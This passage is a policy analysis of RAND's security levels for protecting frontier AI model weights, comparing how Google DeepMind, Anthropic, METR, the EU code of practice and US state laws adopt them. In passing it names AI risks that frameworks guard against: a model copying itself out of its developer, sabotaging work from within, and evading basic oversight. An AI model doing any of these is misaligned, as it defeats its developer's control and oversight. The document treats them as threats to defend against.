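*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) offers a partial answer. Ordinary language compresses extremely well, so a developer that compresses its model's responses can set a lower cap and still send customers the same content. The paper also sketches a design in which the most capable model answers questions in only a few bits and a weaker model outside writes out the full text. The argument assumes that weights are harder to compress than text, so the defender gains less if Brown's factor is large. Anthropic uses limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which suggests that some developers consider them workable.

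Nobody has settled on the right limit. For researchers running their own code at SL3, RAND suggests a total of less than 1 percent of the weights a year, or 20 gigabytes for the 2-terabyte file. But it also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts, which would allow up to 600 gigabytes a year, 30 times that total. RAND said the SL4 threshold needed more research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard from a non-profit task force, also makes a hardware cap central to its design and still lists the threshold as an open question.

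### Borrowed standards and checkable items

RAND's lists include existing standards, mostly from the US government. A developer that already follows one of them has done part of the work, and an examiner can consult its more detailed text. The table shows the level at which each standard first appears. For each level, it also gives one item that an examiner could answer yes or no and one that needs judgement.

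| Level | Borrowed standard | Yes or no | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | CISA zero trust, "Traditional" stage | Does the encryption use at least 128 bits? | Is important software reputable? |
| SL2 | CISA "Initial" stage; NIST Secure Software Development Framework | Are all laptops free of weights? | Do managers promote a security mindset? |
| SL3 | CISA "Advanced" stage; NIST SP 800-171; CMMC 2.0 Level 3 | Can at most 20 people copy the weights? | Is an interface hard to abuse? |
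| SL4 | CISA "Optimal" stage; FedRAMP High; SLSA Level 3 | Do staff keep phones and laptops away from the protected setup? | Is investment in advanced security systems "significant"? |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI | Does at most 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network? | Is a hardware supplier reliable enough? |

Zero trust means that a system checks every user and device each time, instead of trusting those already inside the company network. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes four stages of adopting zero trust. RAND's lists move up one stage per level and reach the last at SL4. NIST SP 800-171 sets rules for contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified government information. CMMC is the Defense Department's certification scheme for such contractors. Its Level 3 was still unfinished in 2024, so RAND listed it as a future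 measure.

FedRAMP High is the US government's requirements for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. SLSA covers how software makers record the way they built a program. It is a modest safeguard because it doesn't show that the source code is free of tampering. Top Secret/SCI is the protection the US government gives its most closely held intelligence.

RAND adopts the measures in these standards but doesn't require certification. A developer can meet SL3 without passing the CMMC assessment, SL4 without a FedRAMP certificate, and SL5 without government accreditation. This keeps the lists usable for private companies, but it also removes the outside check that gives the original standards much of their value. One requirement can't be met as written, because RAND asks for sealed devices to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment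 that has only four levels.

Some items are easier to check than their names suggest. The detailed list gives numbers for "general increased capacity" of the security team: at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff at SL3, whichever is larger, and about 100 people at SL4. An examiner can count them, though a count doesn't show how capable they are. Several other figures, including the hourly sweeps and the 5 percent output cap, are only examples, so a developer that picks a different number hasn't clearly failed.

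### The cost to research

Many of the stronger measures work by removing conveniences for researchers. Popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside, needs full access to the weights, so it is incompatible with all three SL3 interfaces. Researchers would have to rebuild these tools or work in the isolated room. Sensitive actions also have to wait for a security review, which can cause significant delays.

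At SL4, RAND expects much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience. The security team can veto decisions about networks, products and working conditions even when the company loses money as a result. At SL5, security also comes before keeping the service running, so if the model breaks down, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. RAND thought better interfaces could considerably reduce the conflict between security and research, since researchers who can run an experiment through a safe interface don't need the weights file.

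Government practice may not transfer well to AI companies. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in US insider programmes, where people know only what their own task requires, would reduce productivity too much to be practical. She also called US security clearances too slow for the industry, which employs many foreign engineers whom it can't easily replace, and doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. If she is right, a company that copied government security in full might lose some of the people it needs to stay at the frontier.

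Because of the output cap, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires large transfers of weights between sites to be made on encrypted physical media, which they concede may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres. RAND generally advises developers to finish one level before paying for the next, but to start early on measures that take years, such as changes to data centres.

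### Why SL5 was out of reach in 2024

In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". The main difficulty was serving customers securely. A developer can train and study a model on an isolated network, though this has drawbacks, but RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

RAND proposed a new version of the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and uses it on request without revealing it. The organisations that underpin secure connections on the web protect their most important keys with HSMs. An HSM for AI would hold the model's weights, run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no function for exporting the weights. RAND knew of no such device and left many design questions open, including how thousands of them could work together at the speed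 a large model needs.

Later hardware has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which are newer than those RAND considered, still relied on a TEE in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code. An attacker who defeats the main processor could therefore undermine the AI chip's protection. Chip makers also still did not promise to resist physical attacks, a shortcoming RAND had noted two years earlier. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the dependence on the main processor. Commercial chips also lack a defence against attackers who combine several permitted operations to leak data.

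New security features take years to get into a chip, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to press manufacturers now. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but lists whether suitable chips will exist in time as an open question. RAND considered a commercial service, while the task force is planning for a company whose most valuable model does research internally and has no connection to outside networks. That makes SL5 easier to reach, but it doesn't settle whether a developer could sell access to a model at that level. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart still listed whether a model at SL5 could keep answering requests at all as an open problem.

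## Which levels developers' safety frameworks name, and how firmly

Of the twelve developers whose frameworks METR lists, only Google DeepMind and Anthropic appear to name a numbered RAND level, and neither promises unconditionally to reach it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level for each dangerous capability but lets the company accept other security measures it considers adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends SL4 to the whole industry for two capabilities, but Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

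### The twelve frameworks

The table uses version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's. For the other ten developers, it uses the documents that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed in December 2025.

| Developer | Framework | RAND level | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | SL2 with additions, SL3, SL4 | A recommended level "generally aligned" with RAND's |
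| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | SL4 | An industry recommendation "roughly in line with" RAND's level |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | None | Its own "High" and "Critical" standards |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | None | Protection as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | None | Protection against a motivated non-state attacker |
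| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | None | Stronger measures for models with higher risk ratings |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | None | Extra measures once a model reaches a critical threshold |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | None | Access for essential staff only |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | None | Its own scale of security levels |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | None | Measures based on RAND's advice, without a level |
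| Naver | AI Safety Framework | None | No stated target |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | None | General security controls |

A framework that names no RAND level may still require strong security, but it is harder to compare with the others. For example, xAI defines its security target in terms of a non-state attacker, which could be a lone professional (OC2) or a crime syndicate (OC3), so the target could correspond to SL2 or SL3.

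Developers also revise their frameworks often. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023 and Google DeepMind four since May 2024. Both replaced the version on METR's December list within five months, so the other ten frameworks on that list may also have newer versions.

The next table covers the two companies that name a level. It shows which capability triggers each level, how the company words the requirement and what would excuse the company from it.

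| Company and capability | Level | Wording | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ | "Recommended security level" | The company judges other security adequate, or judges open release worth the risk |
| Google DeepMind: substantially faster AI progress | SL3 | The same | The same |
| Google DeepMind: automation of any Google team that improves AI | SL4 | "We recommend", with an appeal to the whole field | The same |
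| Anthropic: help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | None | "We will maintain or improve" its existing ASL-3 protections | Specific measures may change |
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | SL4 | "Would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Applies to the industry as a whole, and depends on who the likely attackers are |
| Anthropic: automated research | SL4 | The same | The same |

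### What Google DeepMind means by a level

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Once a model reaches one, the company makes securing the model's weights a condition of further development. It doesn't require safeguards on how people use the model until release or, for models that speed up AI research, until high-risk use inside the company.

For each threshold, Google DeepMind recommends what it considers the minimum security that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and adds that its own security may commonly exceed these levels. These recommendations describe what every developer should do. The company's own obligation comes from a separate part of the framework, which also contains a provision that would let it avoid that obligation.

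Google DeepMind says in a footnote that its levels align with RAND's goals and principles, not with RAND's control lists, and it quotes RAND's own warning about those lists in support. The company's SL4 therefore doesn't require a hardware cap on outgoing data or four independent layers of defence, although both are on RAND's list. Google DeepMind gives only short examples of what each level "may include". The SL3 examples are measures that stop one person from acting alone, harden the infrastructure and prevent data theft. The SL4 examples add isolation of the weights, better data-centre security and fewer points of attack.

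Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, recommended SL2 for all three misuse thresholds, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 raised this to "Security Level 2+", which isn't on RAND's scale. It adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The company's examples include insider risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, tests that imitate well-resourced attackers, and a round-the-clock incident response team.

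Insiders and well-resourced criminals are RAND's OC3 attackers, so SL2+ is aimed at much the same people as SL3 without requiring the same level of protection against them. The clearest difference in Google DeepMind's examples is that preventing "unilateral access" first appears at SL3. None of its SL2+ examples would necessarily stop a single authorised employee from copying the weights.

The company changed the level but kept the same explanation. In both versions, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as an OC3 group. That was a reason to stop at SL2, so it doesn't explain why the company now wants defences against OC3 groups. The changelog gives the new level's purpose but no argument for it.

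Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, although it accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, which would point to SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale. It reasons that defenders could use AI too and that society could adapt after a theft, so the harm to innovation from stronger security would probably outweigh the benefit. The SL2+ recommendation therefore doesn't imply that Google DeepMind expects only criminals and insiders to try to steal the model.

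RAND's levels address theft of model weights but not tampering. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind also extends its security levels to tampering, using them for "exfiltration or unauthorized modification" of weights. It relies on them, too, to help stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Google DeepMind acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scale for the risks of automated AI research, but uses it for those risks as "the most useful reference in this area".

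### The clause that accepts other security

A model that has reached a threshold meets Google DeepMind's security condition if its weights have the recommended level of protection, if the company decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, or if the company "otherwise assess[es] that the level of security applied is adequate". As an example of adequate security, the company gives existing measures that match or exceed those protecting other models with similar capabilities or risks.

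The clause doesn't specify which other models count. Suppose a rival has a model that can do the work of its own research teams and protects it at SL2. Google DeepMind then builds an equally capable model and protects it at SL3. Its framework recommends SL4, but SL3 exceeds the rival's security, so the company could judge it adequate and proceed. If the rival had a similar clause, it could later move up to SL3 and cite Google DeepMind as its reason for stopping there, so both companies would follow their own frameworks without reaching SL4.

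The clause was already in version 3.0, which introduced the conditions for accepting a model's risk with the words "if, for example", so they were only illustrations. Version 3.1 made the conditions firmer by dropping those words, but it kept the alternative to the recommended level.

Google DeepMind also reserves the right to adjust the levels as its understanding of the risks changes, for example if a model is only slightly more capable than public models with weaker security. Version 3.1 of its framework introduced a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, which have no recommended RAND level. One of them covers a model that can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. For that model, the company only has to assess the model's security as adequate.

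In each case Google DeepMind makes the assessment itself. Its framework mentions penetration tests of Google's security infrastructure, but doesn't require an outside party to confirm that a model's protection matches the recommended level. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called SL2+ an improvement but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

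### Anthropic's first policy and the RAND report

In the first version of its policy, dated September 2023, Anthropic (2023) based its summary of security measures on a "forthcoming RAND report" and said it had consulted the report's authors. It promised to publish a fuller list of its measures once the report was out.

Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It didn't use RAND's levels, which RAND published in final form eight months later. At ASL-3, attackers without state backing should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be unable to do so "without significant expense". Many of the ASL-3 measures resemble RAND's later SL3 list, including central storage of the weights, access through interfaces instead of downloads, approval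 by more than one person, searches of the premises for intruders, and a test team that knows the system's design and code.

Anthropic tied this scale to a promise that if its models became more capable faster than it could secure them, it would pause further scaling or delay their release. In a footnote, it added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one, because that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom". Google DeepMind now accepts a comparison with rivals as evidence of adequate security, which is close to what Anthropic ruled out in 2023.

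### The ASL-3 Security Standard

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to focus on results instead of specific controls. It moved the detail that might have made the promise checkable into "non-binding descriptions" of planned measures, which it published at the same time and still carries on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The measures include temporary instead of permanent access to weights, fake weight files to catch intruders, and sweeps for hidden surveillance equipment.

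Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed RAND's report, along with government advice and general security standards, as outside guidance with which Anthropic would align "where appropriate". Anthropic also expected about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and the policy called for audit plans, including independent tests by well-known experts.

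ASL-3 is not the same as SL3, despite the similar names. They cover many of the same outside attackers, since ASL-3 includes organised cybercrime groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but they differ on insiders. SL3 covers even a senior researcher with access to sensitive systems, while version 2.2 left the employees best placed to steal the weights out of ASL-3. It limited ASL-3's insider coverage to "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from people who neither have nor can request even temporary access to systems that process the weights.

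Anthropic made this exclusion in May 2025. Earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The company argued that, for weapons, the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to come from a jailbreak (tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards) than from theft. It also thought that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk. For the first of its two AI research thresholds, it expected the danger to come from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, not from stolen weights. These arguments concern how much security a model needs, and don't make ASL-3 equivalent to a RAND level that covers the excluded people.

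Version 2.2 was still firm about what Anthropic would do if it fell short of the ASL-3 Security Standard. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as an isolated network. If those failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

The next level, ASL-4, was much vaguer. Anthropic had bound itself to apply ASL-4 security to some future models. In version 2.2 it said it expected that security to protect weights from state-level attackers, but left the details for a later update. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped its general commitment to define the evaluations for the next level in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups.

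### From a company promise to an industry recommendation

Version 3.0 replaced this structure in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The changelog for versions 3.1 to 3.4 records several changes to the thresholds and procedures, but none to the recommended security level.

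SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations, which call for it at two thresholds. The first is a model that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The second is a model that could automate research. For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on defence against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic doesn't commit to a RAND level for either threshold.

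Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 can also change. RAND defines the level by a fixed class of attacker, whereas Anthropic says that the necessary security depends on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, and that members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. The recommendation might therefore fall below SL4 if a treaty brought the most capable states into the regime, or rise above it if a top-priority operation by a state outside the regime seemed plausible.

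Anthropic no longer uses ASLs to define the security that future models will need. It found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about its risks. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

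Some binding commitments remain, but they depend on competitors. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will delay development as needed until it has one or loses its lead.
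- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when its policy doesn't require it, and it must discuss in its regular Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and meets the recommended safeguards. It could therefore have to disclose that it was below SL4, but it might not have to stop.

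### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on all AI developers together. If one company pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protection determine how fast AI advances. The company that paused falls behind the frontier and loses some of its ability to do safety research and influence others. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

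Google DeepMind makes a similar point about security specifically, saying that its recommended levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. Stronger security at one company does little good if a thief can steal a similarly dangerous model from another.

An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 40 percent chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year, which SL4 would cut to 5 percent. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is as follows.

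| Companies at SL4 | Calculation | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.6⁴ | 87 percent |
| One | 1 − 0.95 × 0.6³ | 79 percent |
| All four | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 19 percent |

If a single company moves to SL4, the overall risk falls by only about 8 percentage points. This assumes that the four models are interchangeable. If only one company has a model that can automate AI research, its move to SL4 cuts the chance that such a model is stolen from 40 percent to 5 percent, whatever the others do. The case for acting alone is therefore strongest for the leading company. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this, since the company promises in it to delay when it has a clear lead. But the promise requires clear evidence about competitors' secret work, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether it has such a lead.

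Critics of the change can also cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which treated the same competition as a reason to hold firm. If each company relaxes its standards because others might, every company has an excuse and the weakest standard spreads. Anthropic now says it can still push the industry forward through example, technical work and lobbying for regulation. That may be more honest than a promise it expects to break, but it puts less pressure on rivals to match it and leaves outsiders with less they can hold the company to.

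The argument from competition also applies better to a pause than to security. A company that stops training loses ground to its rivals, but one that protects its weights keeps those rivals from taking its most valuable product, so it has a commercial reason to pay for at least some protection. SL4 reduces productivity so much that competition could plausibly stop a company from reaching it on its own, but competition is a weaker reason for not committing to any RAND level at all.

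### A model that automates AI research

Automated AI research is the best capability for comparing the frameworks, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic both attach SL4 to it and have similar concerns about it. Google DeepMind fears that a thief with enough computing power could use a model capable of such research to quickly build far more powerful ones. Anthropic expects the other dangers in its policy to develop very quickly once AI speeds up AI research. The table includes Anthropic's 2025 policy, to show what changed, and OpenAI's framework, which uses no RAND level.

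| Framework | Capability | Security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.1, lower threshold | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | Recommended, with an alternative |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, upper threshold | Does the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | SL4 | Recommended, with an alternative |
| Anthropic 2.2, lower threshold | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-3 | Required |
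| Anthropic 2.2, upper threshold | Causes a dramatic acceleration in AI development | At least ASL-4 | Required |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Replaces all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation | About SL4 | Recommended to the industry |
| OpenAI 2, "Critical" threshold | Fully automates AI research | No RAND level | Development stops until OpenAI has defined a sufficient standard |

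The capabilities that trigger SL4 at the two companies overlap without matching, as three made-up models show.

| Made-up model | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Anthropic 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes AI progress half as fast again | Probably SL3 | No RAND level |
| Doubles the speed of AI progress, but people still do part of the work | SL3 | About SL4 |
| Replaces all researchers at four times their cost | SL4 only if Google counts the cost as comparable | About SL4 |

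Google DeepMind's framework applies earlier, but Anthropic's moves to SL4 at a point where Google DeepMind's may still recommend SL3. Google DeepMind chose the lower level because it expects faster progress to come from models built into a company's whole way of working, so a thief who got only the weights would gain less. Anthropic has revised its two-condition threshold twice since February 2026 and writes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". In July it clarified that a steady overall pace of progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

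Experts also disagree about whether SL4 is the right level for this kind of model. The task force drafting the SL5 standard aims for SL5 instead.

RAND's vocabulary lets readers compare Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Without it, they couldn't easily tell whether Anthropic's ASL-4 matched Google DeepMind's SL4. But it hasn't produced a shared requirement, because the companies reach the level at different points, Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's goals but not its control lists, and Anthropic lets the relevant attackers vary. If several rivals were close behind with no better security, either company could apply SL3 protection to a model that automated its research and still comply with its own framework.

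## How laws, codes and policy proposals use the levels

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all address the security of frontier models, but none requires a RAND level. The EU code came closest, as a draft called for developers to meet SL3, but the final version lets each developer name the attackers it will defend against. RAND's levels appear more often in nonbinding model policies and proposals.

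### The EU's code and its drafts

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for the European Commission. The Code is voluntary and sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. In a statement published with its *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

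The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). It dealt with safety and security in a single measure, and respondents asked for something more concrete. In response, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published that December, would have required signatories to protect their weights from insiders and from determined, well-funded non-state attackers, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It only encouraged SL4 or above, for developers that expected states to attack them. The drafters wrote that they thought SL3 was appropriate and that they expected comments on the choice.

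The word "benchmark" left the requirement unclear. RAND uses it for a level's list of controls, so a signatory might have had to implement every SL3 measure. But the drafters also wrote their own list, which was much less specific. For example, it called for limits on how many people could access the weights directly, but did not include RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 people. It also did not require two independent layers of defence. A developer that had done everything on the drafters' list could have claimed to comply while falling well short of RAND's list. The drafters also applied SL3 to "unreleased algorithmic insights", which RAND had left out of its scale. RAND published separate levels for those only in 2026.

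The third draft came out on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). METR used it to write an example policy for developers, the *Safety and Security Framework*. Under this policy, a developer would "meet at least the RAND SL3 security goal", and would move up to the SL4 goal once it could reasonably foresee OC4 attackers. This suggests that the third draft kept SL3 but referred to the security goal instead of RAND's list of controls. That gives developers more freedom, because they can reach the goal with measures that aren't on the list.

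The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) and came out in July 2025. It has each signatory write its own "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop, and does not set a level itself. The table compares the final version with the second draft.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
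|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | The signatory specifies them, and must include non-state outsiders and insiders |
| RAND level | SL3, with SL4 or above encouraged against states | None |
| What the signatory protects | Weights and related assets, such as algorithmic insights | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, if the signatory's own expertise is inadequate |
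| Confidential computing | Once available and practical | As appropriate |
| Numerical targets | 100 percent of copies and access points (proposed) | None |

In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs wrote of difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but they didn't discuss this change in particular.

### What a signatory has to do and show

A signatory's Security Goal must cover non-state attackers and insiders, the two groups in RAND's OC3, but the Code doesn't specify how strong they are. Suppose one developer describes its non-state attacker as a single professional with a few weeks and $10,000, and another describes ten professionals with several months and $1 million. Both descriptions satisfy the requirement to include a non-state attacker, but the first corresponds to SL2 and the second to SL3's outside attackers. The goal must take account of the current and likely future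 capabilities of the developer's models, so the European AI Office, which supervises these developers, could object that the first developer's goal is too low for a dangerous model. However, the Code sets no fixed minimum attacker strength that the Office could cite.

The Code is more specific about security measures. Signatories keep a register of every place where they store weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security and check at least every six months who is authorised to use them. They also run background checks on anyone who might reasonably gain access. A signatory may replace a listed measure if the alternative achieves the same objective. RAND also advises that a different arrangement can reach the same goal, but under the Code the developer has to justify the substitution to a regulator.

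The Code also covers some dangers that RAND excluded. Signatories must guard against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its work, and must check training data for tampering. The Code requires no security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. RAND also treats public availability as a reason for less security, but lets the developer decide how much weight to give it.

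Before a model goes on sale in the EU, the signatory sends the AI Office a report on it. The security part contains:

- the Security Goal;
- every security measure in place;
- an explanation of how the measures meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or other guidance "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report";
- a justification for each substituted measure.

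The Code's security rules mention RAND's report only in the second-last item. A developer may therefore cite SL3 to support its argument, but can also rely on another standard. The signatory has to attach any available reports from independent security reviews, and may black out passages only where national security law requires it. If the model is among the signatory's most capable on the market, the signatory generally updates its report at least every six months.

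These duties could make a claim to a RAND level easier to check, since the AI Office would see the measures behind it. The public would see much less, because the Code calls for publishing only summaries, and only where necessary. The AI Office also needs people who can judge what it receives. The chairs backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that the office had too few people to follow developments at the frontier.

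The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to meet the Act's own requirement of adequate protection. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market.

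### SL3 after the Code dropped it

METR rewrote its example policy after the final Code came out. In the summary of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the developer promises protection against "threat actors" and names no level. SL3 is still there further down, as the security that a developer should have before it builds a model with any of three abilities:

- it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours;
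- it can give non-experts guidance that significantly raises their chance of making or using a chemical or biological weapon that kills more than 100 people;
- it can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these thresholds or safeguards, that developers can choose others, and that these safeguards may not be enough. So a company that copied the document would have promised SL3 at METR's suggestion, without European law requiring it.

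The example also shows how easily a level can change. In the earlier version, METR asked for SL4 or above at its threshold for AI research and warned that nobody had yet developed the necessary measures. In the August version, it asks for SL3 "or higher" at the threshold in the list above. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach about SL4 once AI progress has doubled in speed. Its threshold differs from METR's August one, since researchers can work twice as fast without doubling the overall pace of progress, but a developer choosing a level would still find different recommendations in the two documents.

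### American state laws

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company, and how they take account of national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law does not require an outside audit of the weights' protection. It also sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could satisfy the disclosure rule by honestly describing protections that meet only SL2.

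SB 53 may still give a RAND level legal force indirectly. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that writes "we will protect this model at SL3" in its framework therefore creates a duty that California can enforce. The strength of that duty depends on the company's wording. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends levels but can replace them with any security it judges adequate, so a level it recommends would be hard to enforce as a promise. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

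Under this arrangement, a developer that names a precise level takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate safeguards", so its lawyers may advise it to be vague. A law that set a minimum for all developers would remove that extra risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, required developers to describe reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. That wording was closer to a security goal than California's, but it didn't specify how sophisticated the attackers might be or which protections would count as reasonable. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's model of published frameworks.

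### The White House accord and government standards

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It could matter for security levels because auditors need a standard to assess companies against. If the companies choose that standard themselves, one auditor may check weight security against SL3 while another checks only that the company followed its own policy, and both auditors could report success.

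Government standards bodies might supply a common measure, but their work on AI starts from ordinary computer security. In August 2025, NIST proposed to write overlays for AI, including one for AI developers. An overlay is a set of additions and changes to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. NIST grades the catalogue's standard sets of controls by how much harm a breach would do, whereas RAND grades its lists by how strong the attacker is. A developer could therefore apply NIST's strictest set without knowing whether it would stop an OC4 operation.

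The UK has started with a voluntary minimum for AI systems in general, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The government intends the code to help create a global standard for baseline security requirements at ETSI, a European standards body. A baseline is useful for the many organisations that build or use AI, but a developer whose weights a foreign state wants needs to know how far above the baseline to go.

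### Who should pay for the highest levels

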